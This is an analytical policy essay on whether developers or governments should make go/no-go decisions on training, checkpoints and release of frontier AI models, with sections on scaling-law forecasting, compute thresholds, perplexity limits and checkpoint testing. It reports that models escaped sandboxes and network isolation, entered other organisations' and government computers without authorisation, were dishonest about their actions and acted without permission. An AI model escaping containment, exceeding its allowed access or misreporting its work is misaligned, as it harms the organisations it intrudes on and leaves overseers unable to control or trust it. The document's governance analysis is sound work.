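# Who should decide whether a frontier AI model is trained, continued and released

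## Three decisions and two ways of dividing them

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI system at or near the limit of what current methods can produce. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines the class as highly capable models that could have abilities dangerous enough to pose a severe threat to public safety. Many of the precautions it proposes apply before anyone knows whether a given model has such abilities. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta build these models on clusters of specialised chips and sell access to them or publish them for download.

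Someone can decide whether to proceed with a frontier AI model at three points: before training, at checkpoints during training, and before release. In the United States, the developer has normally made all three decisions. In July 2026, an OpenAI system broke out of a secured test environment and into the computers of Hugging Face, another AI company. This was the most prominent of several such cases reported in The Korea Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026). WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes bills that members of Congress from both parties have since pushed to give the government a larger role. The bills differ considerably on which decision the government should make.

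### One training run, from plan to public

Before a training run, the developer decides how large the model will be, what data it will learn from and how much computing it will use, and reserves the chips. No model exists yet. Smith (2024) points out in *Licensing Frontier AI Development* that the system starts as random numbers with no abilities. Stopping at this point costs less than stopping later, though the developer has already committed a great deal of money. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion piece in Common Dreams, relays reports that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade, about 80 per cent of it non-cancellable. Refusing one run does not recover that money, but it frees the chips for other work.

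The next phase is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text and other data at large scale. The developer periodically saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, which its staff can test. It can stop at any checkpoint and keep the saved model, giving up only the remaining training. By the end, the developer has paid for the whole phase and has a base model, which has broad knowledge but is not yet very good at long tasks.

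Reinforcement learning (RL) trains the base model to act. The model attempts tasks, often with tools such as a code interpreter, and receives a reward for success. OpenAI stopped work in this phase twice in 2026. In August it paused RL for two weeks on models it meant to deploy, and it kept its largest planned RL run on hold for longer while smaller runs continued, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The company reported significant costs and delays from the security work that accompanied the pause. In September a model in training got through a flaw in its network isolation, and OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. That figure comes from *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, published by the Chinese technology site IT之家, which adds that OpenAI can now cut off a research workload's output within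 35 seconds of an order to stop. Deciding who may give that order, and on what evidence, is harder than carrying it out, which is evidently manageable.

Internal deployment, in which the developer's own staff use the model for practical work, comes after training or between rounds of it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides the life of a model into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. By internal deployment, the developer has paid most of the cost of building the model, and stopping also takes a useful tool away from its engineers.

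Developers usually release a model in steps, first to selected partners under conditions and then to everyone. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can still withdraw it after a general release, but if it publishes the model in full, anyone can keep and modify a copy, so the last effective chance to stop is before publication. In September 2026, OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, The Korea Times reports, the model was not always honest about what it had done and sometimes acted without permission. A developer has the most to lose by stopping this late, because it has already spent nearly all the money and the income is still to come.

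Internal deployment fits awkwardly into a scheme of three decisions. It happens before release, so a law that covers only release leaves that decision to the developer. It fits best with the checkpoint decision, because in both cases the developer can test the model and the public does not yet have it.

### Authority, and things that resemble it

Go/no-go authority is the power to make a proceed-or-stop decision that others must follow. Many of the powers governments now have or are asking for fall short of that.

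Notification is the weakest of the substitutes, because an official who only has a right to be told that a training run is about to begin cannot stop the developer from starting it. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports an interview in which Jay Clayton, who heads President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, said he wants the government "informed" at each step without "holding people back".

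Advice goes further, because the adviser examines the case and recommends something. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it does not seek to mandate requirements. Companies also separate advice from authority. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership has the authority to approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the result. In November 2026 OpenAI also signed agreements with four outside assessors, who get access to checkpoints, training data and source code. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi quotes one of them, Apollo Research, as saying that it will publish two reports and that OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential material, but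 not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Publication could embarrass the company into stopping, but nothing in the terms he quotes lets an assessor order it to stop.

The power to set standards is separate from authority over a training run, though the two are easy to confuse. A standard determines whether a developer can go ahead only when somebody can refuse permission, or order a stop, because the developer has failed to meet it. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a policy proposal of November 2026, would have federal agencies define hazard levels and the safeguards each requires, and would place federal examiners inside companies while they build their models. The examiners would have full access to facilities and models, but the proposal states no power to halt a run.

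The state can hold real authority through a licence, which makes the developer wait for approval, or through a stop power, which lets the developer proceed unless the state intervenes. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would create a stop power. According to WLRN, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development when its actions present an "imminent catastrophic risk". Anthropic has circulated a narrower draft. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, only a federal judge in the District of Columbia could order a suspension, at the Commerce Department's request, and only for an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people. The draft bars every other agency from suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use. To use a stop power,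 the state has to notice the danger, prove it and act in time to prevent harm. In a training run that lasts weeks, this may matter more than the wording of the legal test.

### The eight assignments

In a state-first division, the state decides whether training may start, and the developer decides at checkpoints and at release. In a state-last division, the developer decides whether to start training, and the state decides at checkpoints and at release, or at release only. Most published proposals divide the decisions differently.

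Smith, a policy analyst at the RAND Corporation, describes three designs. The state could grant one licence before development begins, which the developer would keep by meeting requirements throughout training and deployment. It could grant a separate licence for each stage. Or it could license only release, with approval depending on how the developer trained the model. Anderljung and colleagues start with a licence to deploy, like those for medicines, and argue that a licence to develop may be a useful complement because thieves can steal a model before deployment, developers already use models internally and on a small scale before wide release, and some models may never be meant for wide release. They would reserve licensing for the highest-risk activities.

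Two proposals in Congress would give the federal government a say in advance. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, is still in committee and would require government authorisation to develop qualifying advanced models and approval before deployment. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a Senate draft would create a duty of care for AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models.

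Each of the three decisions can be assigned to either of two holders, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible assignments. Each row below shows who normally makes each final decision, excluding emergency stop powers.

| Start | Checkpoints | Release | Who proposes or practises it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Developer | Developer | Current US practice; Anthropic's draft bill |
| Developer | Developer | State | State-last, narrow form: Anderljung and colleagues' licence to deploy; Smith's release licence; the Senate draft |
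| Developer | State | State | State-last, wide form: none of the proposals above, though the FRONTIER Act would let the state intervene in an emergency |
| Developer | State | Developer | None of the proposals above |
| State | Developer | Developer | State-first: Smith's single licence, if its conditions are fixed rules |
| State | Developer | State | Anderljung and colleagues' two licences; Smith's licence for each stage; the Sanders–Casar bill |
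| State | State | Developer | None of the proposals above |
| State | State | State | Smith's single licence, if the regulator may withdraw it on the strength of test results |

The state-first row has few supporters. People who want the state to decide at the start generally want it to decide at release as well, since a regulator that insists on judging a model before it exists is unlikely to decline to examine the finished one. The closest real case to start-only control is a lawsuit. The Korea Times reports that Florida's attorney general has asked a court for an order against OpenAI, and that his demands include that no new models be developed without additional safeguards. That would set a condition on starting, without an official who grants permission.

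The top row describes practice, with some qualifications. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the research group METR, shows that developers' own safety policies commonly include commitments to halt development if worrying capabilities appear before the safeguards are ready. In 2023, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* already described readiness to pause development or deployment as emerging good practice. The two American arrangements of 2026, a scheme for government scrutiny before release and a September accord on internal controls and audits, are voluntary, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The companies have since promised to set up internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, with an independent committee to meet by 31 January 2027, according to the Czech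 news site iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). None of these measures moves a decision to the state, though export controls briefly did. The News International reports that access to two Anthropic models stopped on 12 June 2026 because of the controls and returned on 1 July.

### What counts as a new training run

"Before training" can refer to more than one moment, because a developer can pretrain one base model and then put it through RL many times, with new tasks, new tools or more compute. Each round can produce a model with different abilities. The run that OpenAI held back in August 2026 was an RL run, so a law that required permission only before pretraining would have given the state no say over it.

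OpenAI now treats RL training as a separate decision. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, says a developer should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. The guidelines cover RL training but not internal or external deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes.

Counting every RL run as a new start would instead be too strict. During the August hold, OpenAI used smaller training runs to study the model's behaviour and check its safeguards. If each of those runs had needed a permit, the rule would have delayed the evidence needed to decide on the large run.

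Existing rules help only partly. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* notes that legal duties often depend on the amount of computing used in training, while the company's own risk framework does not use that measure. *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, a summary on the small trade site Blockport, describes a duty to revise safety reports when later training changes a model's capabilities, though the change triggers only a revised report and not a need for permission. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the Sanders–Casar bill would let the head of a new department define "advanced" AI and move the threshold as the technology advances.

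A workable rule would count as a new start any pretraining run above a set size, and any RL run that would take a model beyond the compute or expected abilities the decision-maker has already cleared. The rule should add up the RL compute along each model's line of descent. Suppose the decision-maker has cleared an amount C of RL compute, and the developer plans three runs of 0.4C each. If each run continues from the model the previous one produced, the third would bring the total to 1.2C and need a new decision. If all three branch separately from the base model, none exceeds the limit. The test of expected abilities is also needed because better training tasks can make a model more capable without more compute. Resuming a paused run under the same plan, or running small experiments within the clearance, would not count as a new start and would fall under the checkpoint decision.

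Under the state-first division, this rule means that a state deciding on both kinds of start gains part of the authority at checkpoints that the table appears to give the developer. Before pretraining, the state can judge only a plan, but before a large RL run its experts can test a working model.

### What the choice turns on

Three facts should settle how to divide the decisions, and the first is how well anyone can forecast danger before training. Anderljung and colleagues observe that overall performance has tended to improve smoothly with more computing and data, while particular abilities can improve quite suddenly. If forecasts can identify the dangerous runs, a state that decides at the start can stop them before much money has been spent and before there is a model to steal. If they can't, the state will have to block harmless runs or allow dangerous ones.

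The case for waiting also depends on how well a model can be tested once it exists, whoever decides. Waiting is worthwhile only if the later decision rests on much better information. That depends on elicitation (the effort to bring out the most a model can do) and on whether the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

Finally, a model can cause considerable harm before release. The AI Security Institute wrote in October 2026 that risks now emerge earlier, during development. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI slowed its training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI has also admitted that its models entered four Australian government websites without authorisation during internal training and evaluation. The Korea Times reports that Australia heard in September about an incident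 that had taken place in June. A state with the power only to refuse a release could not have prevented that incident.

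## What can be forecast before training starts

*What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) lists what a company could tell a government before a large training run: start and end dates, the expected amount of computing, a description of the data, the size and location of the cluster, security measures, testing plans, and the abilities it expects the model to have. Nearly all of these are facts about the plan, but the expected abilities are a forecast, and a decision made before training would rest mostly on that forecast.

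An official can use some of the facts to check the others. Suppose a developer reserves 100,000 chips for 100 days, each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second, and the developer expects to run them at 40 per cent of that speed. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the training compute, the total number of operations in the run, will be 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10^26. In a language model that uses all its parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) for every word, training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (the words and word fragments in the training data). A model with a trillion parameters would therefore train on about 58 trillion tokens. If the developer declares a tenth of that, the plan contains a mistake or leaves something out. Belfield suggests this kind of cross-check, and notes that biological sequence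 data in the training set could point to dangerous biological abilities.

### From compute to loss

In pretraining, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. Perplexity is e^L, where L is the loss. A loss of 0.69 gives a perplexity of 2, which is the uncertainty of a choice between two equally likely tokens.

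Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that loss falls smoothly as models, data and compute grow. A common way to write the relation with compute is

L(C) = E + A·C^(−α)

Here C is the training compute and L(C) is the loss on text that the developer kept out of training. E is the loss that would remain however much compute the developer used, because text is partly unpredictable. A is the removable part of the loss when C = 1, and α determines how quickly that part shrinks as compute grows. To make a forecast, the developer trains a series of small models with the method it plans to use for the large one, measures their losses, fits E, A and α to the results, and extends the curve to the large model's compute.

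For example, let C = 1 be the compute used in the largest small run, and suppose the fit gives E = 0.6, A = 0.4 and α = 0.1. That run has a loss of 1.0. A run with 1,000 times the compute should reach 0.6 + 0.4 × 1,000^(−0.1) ≈ 0.80, and one with 10,000 times the compute about 0.76. The forecast holds only for the method used to train the small models, because a better architecture or cleaner data gives a different curve.

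According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI fitted a curve of this form to models that had used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and without looking at any partial results from it, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss on a body of internal code. The prediction was very accurate.

OpenAI also tried to forecast GPT-4's programming skill on HumanEval, a set of short problems, by extrapolating from models with at most a thousandth of the compute. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were good for most groups, although GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest one. The method works where small models already solve a problem some of the time, since otherwise there is no success rate to extrapolate. It is therefore poorly suited to forecasting a dangerous skill that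 no existing model has, which is more like the 15 problems OpenAI left out.

### Why a good loss forecast can miss a dangerous skill

Loss is an average over all the text in the evaluation set, and a dangerous subject may make up very little of it. Suppose one token in a thousand comes from text about a particular kind of weapon. If the model's loss on that text falls from 1.5 to 1.0, a large improvement, the overall loss falls by only 0.0005, which no one would notice. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark that measures perplexity separately on different kinds of text, because a result on one kind may not carry over to another.

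Even a forecast of loss on the right text can go wrong when someone converts it into a success rate. A task might require one exact sequence of 100 tokens, such as a working command or a correct formula. The probability of producing the whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, which equals e^(−100ℓ) if the average loss on those tokens is ℓ. The table gives this probability for five values of ℓ, along with the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds.

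| Loss per token on the task | Success in one attempt | At least one success in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.7% | 7% |
| 0.04 | 1.8% | 17% |
| 0.03 | 5% | 40% |
| 0.02 | 14% | 77% |
| 0.01 | 37% | 99% |

A forecaster who expects a loss of 0.03 on the task would predict a success rate of 5 per cent. If the forecast is off by up to 0.02 in either direction, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.7 to 37 per cent. The same error would be small in a forecast of overall loss, at 2.5 per cent of a predicted 0.80. For an attacker who can make ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success could be anywhere from about 7 to 99 per cent.

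Real tasks often have a flatter curve than this example, because there may be many correct answers and a model that can run its own code can notice and fix a mistake. Other tasks have a curve at least as steep, because a single error ends the attempt.

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) describes an early example of performance rising steeply with model size. When models of the GPT-3 family were tested on adding three-digit numbers, those with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1 per cent of the sums right, the 13-billion-parameter model got 8 per cent, and the 175-billion-parameter model got 80 per cent. Someone who had only the smaller models' results would have had little reason to expect the largest model to do so well.

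*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) objects that many such jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. On addition problems, success appears suddenly if an answer counts only when every digit is right, but improvement is gradual if each correct digit earns partial credit. Partial credit can therefore help forecasters by revealing a skill while the success rate is still close to zero. But someone who wants a weapon needs one that works, so the official still has to predict how often the model will fully succeed.

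Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues reported a further difficulty in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). They examined five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. A model gets a multiple-choice question right when it gives the correct option a higher probability than any of the wrong ones, so a forecaster has to predict the probabilities of the wrong options too. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 0.20 and the most likely wrong answer 0.10, while a larger model gives them 0.30 and 0.35. The larger model has a lower loss on the right answer (1.20, compared with 1.61) but gets the question wrong.

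More recent studies disagree about how serious this is in practice. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined published results for 46 tasks and found that performance followed a simple scaling law in only 39 per cent of cases. In the rest, it was noisy, stayed flat, rose and fell, got worse with scale or jumped. They also showed that apparently harmless changes to the experiment, such as using a different validation set, could change the trend.

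Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) were more optimistic in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. They skipped predicting loss and fitted benchmark accuracy directly to the training budget. With a fixed ratio of training tokens to parameters, a simple power law described the results well on several popular benchmarks, for models with up to 17 billion parameters trained on up to 350 billion tokens.

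In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024), Bhagia, Liu and colleagues used small models to predict the scores of models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The small models took about 1 per cent of the compute used for the larger ones. The predictions were within 2 percentage points on four tasks, but the average error on four others was 6.9 points.

The studies disagree partly because they tested forecasts under different conditions. Forecasts work well when the developer keeps its method fixed and small models already score above chance on the task, and they work badly when either condition fails. Developers usually change their method for their next frontier model, and regulators worry about skills that earlier models lacked. None of these studies tested long tasks such as breaking into a network, so their success rates probably overstate how accurate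 the forecasts a state needs would be.

### Reinforcement learning needs its own forecast

A model's abilities also depend on the RL that follows pretraining, and the law for loss leaves this out. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single chip) looking for an equivalent. They found that the success rate on held-out problems followed an S-shaped curve:

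R(C) = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the success rate before RL, R_max is the ceiling that the method approaches, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets the steepness of the curve. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and extended it to 100,000, and the run stayed close to the prediction.

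This is a useful result, but the forecast covered only a doubling of compute, whereas OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss covered a factor of 10,000. It also required half of the run to be complete. The ceiling differed between training methods, and two ceilings can be hard to tell apart from early results. For example, two methods might both start from a success rate of 20 per cent, with C_mid at 10,000 GPU-hours and B = 1, but have ceilings of 60 and 80 per cent. After 2,000 GPU-hours, their success rates would be 27 and 30 per cent, a gap that ordinary noise could hide. After 100,000, they would be 56 and 75 per cent.

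Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, also found regular curves. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on mathematical reasoning. Both studies measured success mainly on mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. The curves don't show whether gains in mathematics will lead to gains in hacking or laboratory planning. The most useful evidence for a decision on a large RL run is therefore a smaller pilot run that uses the same method on tasks close to the feared one.

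### Compute as a stand-in for danger

Because a model's skills are hard to predict, lawmakers have often used training compute instead. The developer knows the figure before training, an official can check it against the chips used and the dates of the run, and a very large cluster is hard to hide. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk when its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations.

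Training compute can be a poor guide to which of two models is more capable. Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates how much computing AI models use, concluded in *Why GPT-5 Used Less Training Compute Than GPT-4.5* (2025) that GPT-5 probably took less compute to train, though it is generally more capable. OpenAI had built GPT-4.5 mainly by scaling up pretraining. For GPT-5, released about six months later, it probably started from a smaller base model and put more compute into later training. A licensing rule with a compute threshold between the two would have covered GPT-4.5 but not the more capable GPT-5.

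Training methods also improve. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, it halves three times in two years, so performance that once required 10^26 operations requires about 1.25 × 10^25. A regulator that leaves its compute threshold unchanged will gradually stop catching the models it meant to cover. If it keeps lowering the threshold, it will cover more and more developers whose models are ordinary by then.

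Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, recommend using compute as a first filter to pick out models that deserve closer scrutiny, not as the basis for deciding which safeguards they need. That seems about right, as long as the rule includes another way to catch a small run that uses an unusually good method.

### How the forecasts have turned out

Some forecasts of benchmark scores can now be compared with results. Steinhardt reported in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022) that professional forecasters had expected the best model to score 12.7 per cent on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, by June 2022. The best score was 50.3 per cent. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, they expected 57.1 per cent and the result was 67.5 per cent.

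The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger exercise in 2022 with subject experts and superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) compares their forecasts with what happened on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, the experts gave the actual outcomes a probability of 24.6 per cent, and the superforecasters 9.7 per cent. They gave probabilities of 8.6 and 2.3 per cent respectively to an AI system reaching gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by 2025, which happened that July.

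Forecasters have done better over shorter periods. In AI Digest's survey for 2025, the typical forecasts for benchmark scores were fairly close to the results, although respondents greatly underestimated AI companies' revenue. Respondents knew the current benchmark scores and were extending existing trends by a year. None of these forecasters had a developer's training plan or the results of its small runs. Their record therefore mostly shows how accurately informed outsiders can forecast, and a state with no right to information would be in the same position.

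Developers have also been surprised by their own models. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year when, after an upgrade, one model began to produce answers to them one after another. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* bases this account on an essay by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, in which he also makes the company's case for a new way of measuring progress.

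### Perplexity as a shared measure

On 22 November, Pachocki (2026) proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform common safety standards. He published OpenAI's figures to start the comparison. On 30 November, OpenAI backed perplexity, "used alongside other evaluations", as the most promising basis for shared capability thresholds. Under its proposal, developers would have to prove that their safeguards were adequate before crossing a threshold.

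The figures are log-perplexities, or losses (L), measured on a fixed snapshot of company code that OpenAI kept out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The table shows them beside the abilities that Free Press Journal lists. The middle column is e^(−L), the typical probability the model gave to the correct token, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

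| Loss | Typical probability of the correct token | What OpenAI observed or expects |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation |
| about 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4: productive step-by-step reasoning |
| about 0.76 | 47% | Answers to long-standing mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50–51% | New abilities, which OpenAI cannot name |

The differences in the middle column are much smaller than those in the last column. Pachocki acknowledges that it was not clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which level, and Free Press Journal adds that OpenAI may not be testing for the abilities that come next. A developer can therefore predict the next model's loss fairly well while knowing very little about which abilities it will have.

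Perplexity has an advantage over compute: a more efficient training method improves a developer's loss, even when its compute stays the same. A METR employee, speaking personally, makes this point in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), and calls perplexity a much better guide than compute alone for pacing development. Perplexity also suits decisions made before training, because scaling laws predict loss better than they predict other measures. A state could ask for a predicted loss, set conditions on it, and compare it with the measured loss once the base model exists.

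Mint's *Explained* quotes four limits of perplexity that Pachocki concedes. The most serious for a regulator is that perplexity doesn't reflect advances outside pretraining. Longer step-by-step reasoning, for example, makes a model far more capable without changing its perplexity. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, the published figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from training after pretraining and the shift to reasoning models, so a state that watched only perplexity would have seen a plateau while the company was learning to build them. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3, which may make perplexity more informative now.

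Pachocki also admits that scores are hard to compare across laboratories, since each uses its own data for training and evaluation. Scores also depend on how a model's software divides text into tokens. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total −ln p of 250. One model's software divides the passage into 250 tokens, which gives a loss of 1.0 per token and a perplexity of 2.7. The other's divides it into 200, which gives 1.25 and 3.5. *Perplexity of a probability distribution*, a set of online notes, warns that changing the vocabulary alone can lower the score.

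Dividing by characters instead of tokens solves this problem, because both models then score 0.25. It does not correct for differences in training data. A model trained heavily on code will do well on a test made of code, regardless of its other abilities.

There are doubts about OpenAI's own series too. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that GPT-4o divides text into tokens differently from GPT-4, and that OpenAI may not have corrected for this. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the graph's shape results from how the measurement was made. The blog's author thinks this is unlikely but possible, and notes that OpenAI admits to having a small amount of held-out data. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Google DeepMind researchers object that a low perplexity score does not prove that a model is accurate.

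The other two limits are that perplexity does not correspond to any task people care about and that nobody knows its floor, the E in the scaling law. The floor matters when setting a series of limits on the loss. In the earlier example, where E is 0.6, reducing the loss from 0.80 to 0.76 takes about 9 times as much compute, while reducing it from 0.70 to 0.66 takes about 165 times as much. Pachocki expects smaller gains near the floor to bring larger leaps in intelligence, so evenly spaced limits would allow larger and larger steps in intelligence.

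The proposal is still too incomplete to serve as a rule. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) points out that the range from 0.68 to 0.70 is an extrapolation, not the ceiling Pachocki wants. He has not named a first limit. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) relays a Reuters report that the essay doesn't specify the monitoring milestone a developer would have to reach, how anyone would measure it, or who would verify it. The later OpenAI statement leaves the role of governments open, according to the Greek technology site Infocom, which also cites TechCrunch's observation that outsiders cannot check the published scores.

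Checking a model's perplexity mostly requires access to the model. UK AISI's testing software, Inspect, can already calculate perplexity if the model's server returns the probability of each token in a text. A government would need that access to the base model, and test material the developer has never seen. A developer that reached a perplexity limit could still keep its base model at that level and improve the product through reinforcement learning (RL), so a separate limit on RL would be needed.

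### Whether a state could forecast better than the developer

A state with only the items on Belfield's list would forecast worse than the developer. The list includes the developer's expected capability level, but not the results of the small runs the developer based it on. The state would also miss research that has not yet produced a large run. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki recalls that a project called RLSlow gave OpenAI confidence in mid-2023 that it could scale up the training of reasoning models. The public first saw such a model, o1, in September 2024. An official with complete figures on OpenAI's compute would have had no reason to expect it.

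A state could forecast almost as accurately as the developer if it received the losses of the small runs, with a breakdown by subject, the fitted curves and their past errors, the results of pilot RL runs, and an account of what had changed in the method. It would need staff who can repeat the calculation. They would still be uncertain about which skills come with a given loss, because the developer is uncertain about that too.

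In some respects the state might do better. Laboratories treat their pretraining figures as trade secrets, and Hindustan Times found no comparable numbers from any company but OpenAI. A government that collected them from every developer could see whether different laboratories' models tend to have the same skills at the same loss, and could warn one developer about an ability that had already surprised another. It may also have classified information about weapons or weaknesses in critical systems, which would help it judge what harm people could do with a predicted skill.

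The state also has less reason than the developer to want a reassuring forecast, because a developer whose permit depends on the forecast gains by predicting that its model will be harmless. Officials could discourage this by recording each forecast before training and scoring it afterwards. Under the Brier score, a common method, the penalty is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If a model crossed a danger threshold, its developer would incur a penalty of 0.90 for having forecast a 5 per cent chance of this, or 0.36 for having forecast 40 per cent. But each developer trains only a few frontier models a year, so the state could need several years to tell a biased forecaster from an unlucky one.

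## What tests during training show, and harm that precedes release

A tester with a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training, can observe abilities that a forecaster has to infer. Almost nothing in the smaller GPT-3 models' results suggested that the largest would be able to add three-digit numbers, but anyone with a saved copy of the largest could have found out by giving it some sums. Tests can also be wrong, however, and nobody can run them until a model that might do harm already exists.

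### How developers test a checkpoint

A model partway through pretraining mostly continues text, so testers have to prepare it before they can learn much about its skill at hacking or laboratory planning. In a draft framework of December 2023, OpenAI (2023) planned to test, without safeguards, both base models given prompts tailored to the task and copies trained further for a particular kind of misuse. In the 2025 version, OpenAI added the model's most capable settings, a variant that almost never refuses on safety grounds, and the best available scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps.

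OpenAI first runs automated tests that measure a stand-in for the feared ability, such as skill at solving problems in laboratory work. It decides beforehand what score would suggest that the model may have reached a capability threshold. The company's Safety Advisory Group then considers both the scores and how reliable the tests were, and it can ask for a deeper study by expert attackers, outside evaluators or, for biology, a working laboratory.

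A test gives a false negative when it puts a model below a threshold the model has reached, and a false positive when it puts a model above a threshold it has not reached. OpenAI aims for tests with high recall (few false negatives) and high precision (few false positives). Suppose 4 of 20 checkpoints are over a threshold, and a test flags 5, of which 3 are over it. Recall is 3/4 because the test missed one of the four checkpoints over the threshold, and precision is 3/5 because two of the five flags were wrong.

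False negatives are usually harder to exclude than false positives, because a working attack proves that the model can produce one, while a failure may only mean that the tester gave up too soon. If a model succeeds once in every 100 independent attempts, a tester who makes 20 attempts has about an 82 per cent chance (0.99^20) of seeing no success. Reducing that to 5 per cent takes about 300 attempts, which is expensive when each one lasts for hours, though a patient attacker may well make that many.

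Developers have not always been thorough in eliciting what a model can do. Anthropic (2026) disclosed, in a review of the first year of its safety policy, that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason in writing before answering or taking the best of several answers. The company thought it unlikely that it had badly underestimated its models. OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, because people keep finding better ways to use a model after training ends. A saved model can therefore become more dangerous without further training.

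### Why a result goes out of date

Once a model gets a perfect score on a test, the test can't show how far the model's skill extends or whether the next model is better. Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026 as GPT-6 Astra, scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. That score may also overstate Astra's ability, if the answers were in the training data. To address this, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports, the company built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. During the test, Astra also found and used two flaws that were not publicly known, which it can't have memorised.

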